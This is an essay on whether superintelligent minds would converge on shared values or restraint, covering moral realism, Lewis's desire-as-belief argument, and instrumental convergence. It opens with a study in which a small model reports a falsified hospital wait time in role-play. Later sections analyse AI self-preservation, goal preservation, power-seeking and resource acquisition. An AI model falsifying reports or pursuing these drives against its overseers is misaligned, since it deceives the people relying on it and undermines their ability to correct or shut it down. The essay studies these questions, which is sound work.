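Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared what models judged to be right with what they did. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, but it will receive a bonus if the average is under 30. The bonus would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3, a small open model, said to report 38 minutes. When told that it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios, it went against its own judgement about one time in five.

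Two of the models started from the same Llama 3.1 weights, so they had learned the same things before post-training. Meta's post-trained version acted against its own judgement, while the version from the research institute Ai2 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Reblitz-Richardson also found that thinking about the stakes before acting brought the models' actions closer to their judgement, which gives some support to the view that better reasoning changes conduct. But when following a written rule would harm somebody, OLMo-3 still moved towards following it.

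Another test gave models a shared premise directly. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggested that powerful civilisations or other beings elsewhere may have norms that our own superintelligence ought to respect. The project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* wrote sets of principles that assumed different levels of confidence in this idea. It gave them to several families of models along with 30 moral dilemmas, whose possible answers favoured human welfare, less suffering or the cosmic norms.

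With no principles to follow, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly favoured human welfare and GPT-5.1 mostly favoured reducing suffering. Principles that assumed 90% confidence in the cosmic norms raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers from 18% to 35% and Claude Opus 4.6's by only three percentage points, while GPT-5.1's share fell. Most of these results come from three runs per dilemma, and the principles included instructions about values as well as the premise. When the project removed everything about the cosmos and left only advice on how to reason, Gemini 3 Pro moved even further towards the cosmic answers. Model families therefore responded differently to the same text, but the tests don't isolate the effect of a shared belief.

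### Why shared training weakens the inference

If two newspapers carry the same report, we learn little from their agreement if both copied it from one news agency. We similarly learn little from agreement between language models, because they share much of their training text and their developers use similar methods to turn them into helpful assistants.

Suppose the chance of seeing this much agreement is 0.95 if intelligence leads to shared values, and 0.9 if the models merely share their training. The agreement then multiplies the odds that intelligence leads to shared values by 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would raise their probability for the first from 50% to about 51%.

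Agreement between models that learned from separate sources would be much stronger evidence. Researchers might, for example, train agents in simulated worlds with different histories and no human text, then check whether the agents' goals grew more alike as the agents became more capable. None of the experiments described here does this. A superintelligence that began on another planet would not share our writing or our developers' methods.

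Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Meta's and Ai2's models behaved differently even though they started from the same weights, and GPT-4o's conduct changed after it was trained on 6,000 examples of code. If minds with so much in common can diverge this easily, minds with separate origins have at least as much room to diverge.

A claim that rests only on shared empirical beliefs therefore fails here. In the launch example, it would hold if the shared estimate of the risk were above every agent's threshold. That requires a limit on how much any agent values success relative to how much it minds having a rival, and no forecast of what the probe will do can establish that limit.

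## Could moral knowledge supply a shared motive?

So far Alice and Bob have shared only empirical beliefs. They might come to share their moral beliefs as well, and those might move them both to stay home. The strongest argument of this kind has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Every superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Discovering them would move any agent to act on them.

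Philosophers call the first premise, that moral truths exist, moral realism. The argument needs all three premises because moral truths could exist without anyone being able to discover them, and an agent could discover them without caring about them. The moral motive would also have to outweigh the agent's other motives.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung rejects Olle Häggström's version of the argument. Its premises are fairly popular individually. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably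 lower.

### Judging an act wrong and caring about it

Externalists reject internalism. They think that a person could sincerely judge stealing to be wrong and be no less inclined to steal.

Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also accept that other desires can override the moral motive. Dung sets these weaker versions of internalism aside and argues that even the strongest version would not make a superintelligence moral.

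The argument depends on amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but never feels any pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. In their view, the professor uses the word "wrong" much as an atheist might use "blasphemous", to sort acts the way other people do.

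A superintelligence could be like the professor. It could say that killing is wrong, write the best ethics papers ever published, and then turn everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but Dung writes that this "is not comforting."

If externalism is true, a superintelligence might learn the moral truths through skill at reasoning alone, but it would need some further motive to act on them. If strong internalism is true, moral belief brings a motive with it, but the belief is harder to reach through intelligence, because an agent that feels no moral motive doesn't hold the belief, however skilled it is. The argument for a shared motive works only if skill at reasoning guarantees a moral discovery that in turn guarantees a motive.

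Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. He points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a system that became extremely intelligent would probably become sensitive to moral considerations along the way. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon add that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

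Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a reason to change it. An agent that wants only paperclips would expect changing its goal to result in fewer paperclips, so it might know exactly why paperclips are a poor thing to live for and still have no reason to stop wanting them.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection, which seems to count against the claim that shared beliefs would not produce shared goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't remove. This is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. Dung's better answer is that machines may differ from us. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. This works for a very wide range of rewards, including pointless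 ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended.

To use Railton's suggestion against the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals. Dung leaves open whether an agent could learn a superintelligence's full range of abilities from just any reward. But many abilities that seem to need moral goals, such as winning people's trust, may need only an accurate model of what other people care about.

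### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith tried another way to connect morality with motivation. He proposed defining a desirable outcome as one that all fully rational agents would want. Such agents know all the relevant facts, have no false beliefs, reason correctly, and have worked their desires into a coherent and unified set. Smith (2024) looks back at this proposal in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*.

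The agreement has to include every possible agent. If everyone alive happened to want as much pleasure as possible, that would be an accident, and a world whose inhabitants all wanted something else would have a different morality. So if Smith's proposal had succeeded, it would have covered Alice, Bob and any superintelligence on another planet.

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, which he thought was best explained by people converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) adds a comparison with a priori beliefs, which people can justify without observation, as in mathematics. On this view, we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent a priori beliefs. But if two mathematicians disagree about whether a number is prime, at least one is wrong. Alice's wish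 to reach the stars doesn't contradict Bob's wish to stay home in this way, so it's less clear what would force either to change.

Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that history gives Smith little support. Much past agreement came from bad reasoning, from religious authority, or from arguments addressed to people who were in no position to object. Many of the people who came to agree already shared a moral vocabulary and education. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even agreement among all actual humans wouldn't be enough, because otherwise we could "make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

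Tastes are a difficulty, because no amount of reasoning will make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith answered by treating a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine should go to a good wine bar, and in that sense the beer drinker and the wine drinker want the same thing.

Sobel replies that rational agents would then have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals. He borrows the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Some people treat dressing fashionably as an ideal, and others as a taste.

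Agents who agree completely in Smith's sense may still act differently. Suppose Alice loves the stars, Bob doesn't, and both regard these feelings as tastes. They could agree that an agent who loves the stars should launch and an agent who doesn't should stay home, and Alice would still launch while Bob stayed. For both to stay home, they would need to share an ideal that rules out launching regardless of taste.

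Smith now calls his 1994 attempt to vindicate morality a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each works carefully towards a coherent view and considers the other's premises before rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on principles that people could agree to. We would need to know already what is desirable to say which of them went wrong, but the convergence of rational agents was supposed to establish that.

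Smith has since developed a new argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host, and a good agent is one that succeeds in knowing the world and satisfying its desires.
2. An ideal agent would do what it has most reason to do robustly, meaning that it would still do so if its circumstances were somewhat different.
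3. Its own later desires could get in the way of this, and so could other agents.
4. An ideal agent therefore wants everyone to have the ability to learn and to satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, unless they would use it to interfere with others.

If every superintelligence had these two desires, they would share an important part of their motivation. But Smith's argument is about ideal agents who live among other ideal agents. He recognises that an agent could also get its way by dominating everyone else, but objects that its success would be fragile, because in slightly different circumstances it might not be strong enough. A superintelligence that was far more powerful than its neighbours might not worry much about this. It could also recognise that it falls short of Smith's ideal and not mind, just as a person can accept being a poor chess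 player.

### Irrational or only strange?

Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a good test of whether a preference can be irrational in itself. The man makes no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday's pain will be his and will hurt as much as pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone would.

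Parfit thinks the man is irrational because the day a pain occurs is no reason to care less about it. A follower of Hume could reply that the preference is strange but not irrational, because the man has the facts right and plans well, and there is nothing else to criticise.

Smith's standards fall in between. They count against desires that aren't suitably general, and a desire that makes an exception for one day of the week looks like a clear case. The man's desires also conflict over time, since on Monday he arranges agonies that he will badly want to avoid on Tuesday. He will then have good grounds to complain about his earlier choice, even if nobody else does.

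Even if the man is irrational, this does little to show that Alice is. His preference seems wrong because it makes an arbitrary exception, and her wish to reach as many stars as possible makes none. An agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi has more unified desires than any human being. If rationality required only generality and unity, ordinary human values might be less rational than these goals, because people care about many different things and make exceptions for their own families.

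To call Alice's goal a mistake, we would have to say that reaching more stars isn't worth what she is willing to risk for it. That is a claim about what is worth wanting, so we are back to asking whether moral realism is true and whether such truths would motivate her.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If believing that something is good fixed how strongly a rational agent desires it, agents who shared beliefs about what is good would also share desires. The philosopher David Lewis set out to refute a precise version of this premise in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and gave a simpler proof in a 1996 sequel.

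Let *A* be the statement that the probe stays home. The thesis is that a rational agent's desire for *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability it gives to *A* being good:

desire for *A* = P(*A* is good)

Lewis also assumes that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much the agent desires *A*. The argument then goes like this:

1. If the agent learns *A*, its desire for *A* becomes P(*A* is good, given *A*).
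2. Learning *A* doesn't change the desire, so P(*A* is good, given *A*) = P(*A* is good). In other words, *A* and "*A* is good" are independent.
3. The thesis is meant to hold for every rational agent at every time, so the two must still be independent after the agent learns something new.
4. Learning "*A*, or *A* is good" makes them dependent.

Suppose the agent first gives each of four possibilities a probability of 1/4. It then learns from a reliable source that either the probe is staying home, or it would be good if it did, or both. This rules out one possibility and leaves the other three equally likely.

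| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probe stays home, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probe stays home, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probe leaves, but staying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probe leaves, and staying would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that staying home is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But among the cases in which the probe stays home, staying home is good in half, as before. So the agent now desires *A* to degree 2/3, but would desire it only to degree 1/2 if it learned that *A* was true. This contradicts Lewis's assumption. The same happens with any starting probabilities, as long as the two statements are independent and the agent isn't certain about either.

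Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, keeps the link between desire and belief but makes it conditional. The desire for *A* should equal the probability that *A* is good, given that *A* is true. In the example, this probability stays at 1/2 throughout, so the contradiction disappears. The change is natural because we usually decide how much we want something to happen by imagining that it has happened and asking how good that would be.

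Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that "*A*, or *A* is good" mixes a fact with a value. They treat each possible world as a complete set of facts paired with a complete set of truths about value. If an agent's probabilities for the facts are independent of its probabilities for the values, learning a pure fact does not change its views about value, and Lewis's two assumptions are consistent. When an agent learns something that mixes fact and value, there is no reason to expect its desires to stay the same.

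Lewis's assumption that learning *A* leaves the desire for *A* unchanged is also open to doubt. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, show that it conflicts with the usual reading of the decision theory Lewis was using. On that reading, how much an agent desires something is how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. You would welcome the news that you will survive the day less as you became more certain of it, and not at all once you were certain.

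But Bradley and Stefánsson raise their own objection to the simple thesis. Suppose two friends fall overboard, and you are almost certain that it would be good to save either one. You want both to survive about twice as much as you want just one to survive. The probability that something is good can't double when it is already close to 1, so how strongly you desire something can't equal the probability that it is good.

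The remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. In Bradley and Stefánsson's notation, this is

desire for *A* = Σ *i* × P(goodness is *i*, given *A*)

where the sum runs over every degree of goodness *i*. The debate didn't end there. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think they can keep the thesis consistent if the content of statements about degrees of goodness is allowed to shift as an agent learns.

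*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) offers several ways to avoid Lewis's conclusion, including the reply that his result applies only to extremely idealised agents. That may reassure humans, but it is less helpful here because a superintelligence would presumably be closer to the ideal than we are.

Lewis's proof therefore doesn't rule out a connection between desires and beliefs about goodness, but that connection may not give different agents the same desires. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a person who thinks value is subjective could read "good" as "satisfies my desires". On that reading, Alice and Bob both desire things exactly as much as they expect them to be good, but Alice still launches. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) avoids Lewis's result in a similar way, by letting what counts as good depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Lewis thought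 this way of keeping the connection was too easy, because the connection no longer had anything to do with what is objectively good.

The thesis also concerns only what rationality requires, and an agent could violate that requirement and still be extremely skilled, as Parfit's man is.

### Agreement that runs out

The three premises can also fail in combination, as Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, August 2025). They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and think it is unlikely.

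Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on even after learning that something else was better, doesn't have this desire. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few people now act as if they had it. In their example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would see no justification for favouring their partner over anyone else.

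People already agree widely on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. Once they have cured them all and have the technology to go further, the first may want to create beings in a state of undifferentiated bliss. The second would regard this as close to worthless, because such beings would have hardly any preferences to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

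They expect trouble whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view may well strike most people as weird or even alien. If externalism holds, people could accept that view without being motivated to act on it. If internalism holds, accepting it would motivate them, so they might prefer not to learn it. Similarly, a superintelligence that expected studying ethics to make it care less about its present goals would have a reason not to study ethics.

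If moral realism is false, what is good may depend on what each person would want after ideal reflection. This makes the motive much easier to explain, because the conclusions would come from desires the person already has. But people would start from different desires and might choose different ways of reflecting. To share a goal, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

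One good reply is that human moral disagreement is weak evidence about superintelligent agents. Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are only just able to do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably become better at ethics than any human, but they answer that better reasoners can still reach different conclusions from different starting points, even when nobody makes a factual or logical mistake.

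Another reply is that they set a high standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, but agents who agree much less than that could still agree that one particular act is wrong. This is a fair point in favour of claims about restraint, since two people with very different ideas of a perfect society can both oppose murder. But the agreement would have to extend to agents with no interest in morality, and human opposition to murder is weak evidence about such agents.

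The most promising reply is that we may experience goodness directly. If pleasure is good, and feeling it inclines any mind to believe so, then minds with very different origins could learn the same moral truth in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit, but not enough to be confident in it. It would apply only to minds that can have such experiences, and a superintelligence might not be conscious. Even a conscious one might learn from its pleasure only that it wants more pleasure for itself.

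Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting largely as if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, mainly because they think good actions would achieve more in that case. Their recommendation is not a prediction that convergence will happen.

People could also train AI systems to want whatever is best. If the training worked, and if there are moral truths that the systems could discover, shared moral knowledge might well give them a shared motive. But the motive would then come from the training, and the argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence whose makers wanted something else.

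### Would the true morality favour restraint?

Even if all these difficulties could be overcome and every superintelligence wanted above all to do what is right, they would all refrain from building a successor or settling other stars only if doing so were wrong.

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of welfare in it, so they have a strong reason to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If they are right, a perfectly moral superintelligence might behave more like Alice than like Bob. It could regard an empty galaxy as a terrible waste and accept considerable risk to avoid it. Other moral views give much more weight to preventing suffering or to leaving things alone, and would favour staying home.

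In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" radically different from us. Both groups want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should come next. If the second group is right, an agent that could build a worthy successor might have a duty to do so. Dung notes that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good.

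Smith's newer argument does specify some of what ideal agents would want, but it doesn't settle the matter. His ideal agents want to help everyone and interfere with no one. A successor might be far better at helping but also far more likely to interfere, so an agent with both desires would have to weigh one against the other.

A claim passes this test if its defender can identify a moral truth that forbids the act and explain why an agent that began with no interest in morality would come to believe that truth and put it before its other goals. None of the arguments above passes this test for building a successor or settling space. Without such an explanation, a prediction that all advanced minds will refrain must rest on reasons that would also persuade an agent with no moral motive.

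## Which practical reasons would almost any goal give?

Someone saving to retire early and someone saving to open a restaurant both have a reason to take a better-paid job. Superintelligent agents with different values could likewise agree on a step that helped with all their goals. Such a shared practical reason is the main remaining way to argue that all advanced minds will refrain from something. It could keep both Alice and Bob at home even though they want different things.

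The prediction passes the third test only if the facts give an agent with almost any final goal a reason to refrain, and that reason outweighs the reasons the same goal gives it to go ahead. This condition is hard to meet because the best-known practical reasons that almost any goal would give mostly favour going ahead.

### Five things that help with most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Instrumental succession* recounts that some critics thought the word "drive" made machines sound too human. Bostrom also found it misleading. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

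Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns instrumental reasons. He discusses five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

The first is self-preservation. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi has a reason to keep itself running. But software can copy itself, so an agent might accept losing one copy as long as something else continued to pursue the same goal.

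An agent with a goal such as making paperclips may have more reason to keep that goal than to survive, since it would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed. Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a new final goal, and let others inspect it, so that they would trust it enough to make a valuable deal. It might change its goals because others want it to, or because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal to save memory, if that part would almost never affect a decision.

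Better thinking improves an agent's decisions whatever it is trying to do, though an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. The need for intelligence can also decline, as in Bostrom's example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent has the strongest reason to become more intelligent if it has very ambitious goals and could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

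Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But a technology that helps one agent may harm another. Mechanical looms made weaving more efficient, and the handloom weavers whose skills they replaced had good reason to oppose them.

The last candidate is acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no rivals could use more than the computers it needs to run on, because it could turn spare matter and energy into backups, defences or more computers. Gathering resources would also take much less effort once it could build self-copying probes, since it would need only one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had really made 32, if it had no better use for them. The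 reason is weaker for agents that can't easily gather or use resources, and for those that arrive after others have taken everything.

Better thinking, better technology and more resources all give an agent reason to build and expand. Survival and goal preservation can give it reason to be cautious, because a successor or a stray probe might threaten either. A shared reason for restraint would therefore have to come mainly from survival and goal preservation, and outweigh the other three reasons for nearly every goal.

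### Three end states against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. In a small example that shows the core idea, an agent stands in front of two doors. Behind the left door, it can choose one of three end states, A, B or C, and will stay there forever. Behind the right door, the only end state is D.

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal, so we treat its utilities for the four end states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, whatever the shape of the distribution. Three of the four are behind the left door, so the probability that the agent should go left is 3/4.

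Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2, so the agent has more power behind the left door.

The result holds even if goals aren't random. Any four different utilities, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest utility behind the left door. If an assignment favours the right door, swapping the utilities of D and A gives one that favours the left. The general theorem covers choices where the end states behind one option include a copy of those behind the other. For any set of utilities, at least half of the assignments favour the option with the larger set of end states, leaving out ties.

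Being shut down usually leaves an agent with far fewer outcomes it can reach. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals an agent could have in this game, including goals unrelated to the usual score, would lead it to avoid dying immediately.

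The theorem about end states assumes that the world is finite and fully observable, and that the agent always chooses optimally and cares only about its long-run average reward. The later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends results about power to nearly optimal agents. "Most" also means most of all possible assignments of utilities, counted equally, whereas real designers try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

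The more powerful position is also not always the better one to aim for. In another of their examples, one road leads to a place from which an agent can reach three end states, and a second road leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second road is the best choice with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most goals. An agent that knows what it wants, as a superintelligence usually would, may have little use for extra options.

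A prediction about all advanced minds also needs a probability much higher than 3/4. If everything else stayed the same, the left door would need 99 end states behind it for 99% of agents to choose it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made a similar case for acquiring resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides a universe into regions, some of which the agent doesn't care about. If the resources in those regions are useful elsewhere and can be taken without using up too many others, the agent does best by taking them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that formal work of this kind, including that of Turner and colleagues, often ignores the possibility that an agent cares which choice it made. For example, an agent might prefer calculating pi without interruption to taking a break to gather materials.

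### What if agents could want anything?

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Bostrom's list shows at most that certain things would be useful. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know what it would have to give up to get them.

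To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia herself does, gets a randomly drawn utility. The draws are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

In any single choice between two acts with different consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Every set of desires that favours one act has a mirror image that favours the other, with each high utility replaced by an equally low one. This is true even if one of the acts would make Sia rich.

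The two doors give a different result because the agent has a further choice after going left. Gallow finds the same bias in a game where Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, all known in advance, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so she waits with probability 4/5.

This bias towards keeping options open looks like the most promising source of a shared reason for restraint. An agent that doesn't launch a probe today can usually launch one tomorrow, but it may be unable to call back a probe it has already sent. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because it can't unbreak it. But Sia waits only because she prefers one of the later prizes, and she takes that prize when its day comes. So the bias gives an agent a reason to delay an irreversible act, but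 no general reason never to do it. The bias also disappears if waiting closes more options than acting, as it might if a rival were about to launch.

Gallow warns against confusing having more options with survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so randomly drawn desires would favour it, even though it could kill her.

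Sia also tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it is rarely the best or the worst option. In an example with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable with a probability of about 38% and the least predictable with about 29%. This tendency could count slightly against becoming more intelligent, since Sia can't be sure what a more intelligent version of herself would decide.

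For predictions about every advanced mind, Gallow's most damaging result is a minimum. In a single choice among *n* acts, the probability that Sia chooses any particular one is at least

1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

With three acts, this is 25%. If the goals of advanced minds varied as much as Sia's could, any act on the list could be some mind's favourite.

Choosing desires at random is a strange way to model a mind, however. Sia's utility for a world with a million paperclips would be independent of her utility for the same world with one more. An agent that wants paperclips, or digits of pi, cares about one quantity and is indifferent to most other details, and more resources would usually help it. Gallow grants the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, and accepts that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. I think the five reasons are much more common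 among goals that people might build into machines than among Sia's possible desires. If so, convergence depends partly on which goals agents are likely to have, and facts about their situation can't establish that.

### A reason to do this rather than what?

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different problem. To say that an act promotes a goal, we have to compare it with something, and natural choices such as doing nothing give wrong answers in some cases. Sharadin considers someone who will get a job if they do nothing and lose it if they do anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes their goal of getting the job, but if we compare it with doing nothing, it can't make success more likely. Sharadin therefore proposes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

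The argument about resources then divides into two claims:

- Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather extreme resources rather than none.
- Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather extreme resources rather than moderate ones.

Sharadin thinks the claim about gathering no resources is plausible but not alarming, because agents will rarely have to choose between everything and nothing. The claim about moderate resources would be alarming if it were true, but Sharadin thinks it is false. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars won't help you more than one dollar.

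The gum is an easy case because the goal is small and must be achieved at once. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips also has a small goal, but it has unlimited time to check whether it has succeeded, and another check could always make it slightly more certain. Still, this reason to keep checking would be extremely weak, and a modest downside would outweigh it. Sharadin suspects that the reasons to gather extreme resources are usually very weak, so opposing reasons could easily outweigh them.

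Almost every goal might give an agent a reason to stay home rather than launch an untested probe. It doesn't follow that almost every goal gives a reason to stay home rather than launch one that has passed a thousand tests, or to stay home forever rather than for another century. Anyone who predicts that all advanced minds will refrain from an act must compare refraining with the best version of that act, since a superintelligence would be good at finding it.

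### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's five candidates. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it no longer needs the means.

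Readers challenged this in a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. One commenter adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the second day she does nothing wrong, because she no longer cares about the wall. But on the first day she still wanted it blue, and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting it painted. The commenter concludes that her mistake was deciding not to press the button.

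Southan replied in the LessWrong discussion that keeping a goal is usually a rational way to achieve it, and that the paper claims only that giving up a goal isn't irrational. The paper does not predict that AI systems will change their goals.

For agents that maximise expected utility, the critics seem to be right. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days, and could switch its goal to baking cakes overnight. If it judges both days by its current goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10, so it keeps the goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the same point about any system that cares only about maximising a fixed utility function and can predict the effects of changing it. An agent that judged each day by the goal it had that day would have no such reason to keep its goal. One participant in the discussion noted that it might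 even want to switch at once to a goal that was very easy to achieve.

The dispute matters for restraint because an agent that expects an act to corrupt its goals has a reason to avoid the act only if it cares about keeping those goals. If some advanced minds could give up their goals without being irrational, not all advanced minds would have that reason.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered four other kinds of objection, including ones based on moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He judged them "far from conclusive", but thought they justified some caution about the framework's predictions. That judgement seems fair for the later criticism too. The five reasons probably hold for many goals, but nobody has shown that they hold for nearly all.

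### Bostrom's reasons to leave a technology alone

Bostrom also gives five possible reasons why a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival, might choose not to develop some technology.

| Why a singleton might not develop a technology | What the reason depends on |
|---|---|
| It foresees no use for the technology | What it is trying to do |
| The technology would cost more than it is worth | How much it wants the results, and how soon |
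| One of its final values forbids the technology | That value |
| The technology could make it unstable, or make a collapse worse | Mostly the facts |
| It has bound itself not to develop the technology | What it did in the past |

A final value that forbids a technology gives a reason to avoid it only to agents that have that value. Whether a technology is useless or takes too many resources also depends on the agent's goals, except in extreme cases. No agent has a use for a perpetual motion machine, because nobody can make one work. Self-copying probes, however, would be useless only to a singleton that had nothing to gain from other stars. The resources needed to build them are a matter of fact, but whether the probes are worth those resources depends on the singleton's goals and on how heavily it discounts the future.

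The reason to avoid collapse comes closest to following from facts alone, because a singleton that falls apart will probably fail at whatever it was trying to do. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they have good uses. Nearly every goal would give some reason for such caution, but the strength of that reason depends on the goal, since a singleton with a great deal to gain might accept the risk.

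A binding commitment can hold regardless of what the singleton now wants, so in that sense the reason it gives also follows from a fact. But the fact is that this singleton made the commitment, and a singleton that never made it has no such reason. Anyone who used this reason to support a claim about all advanced minds would have to explain why they would all have made the same commitment.

### Changing the goal

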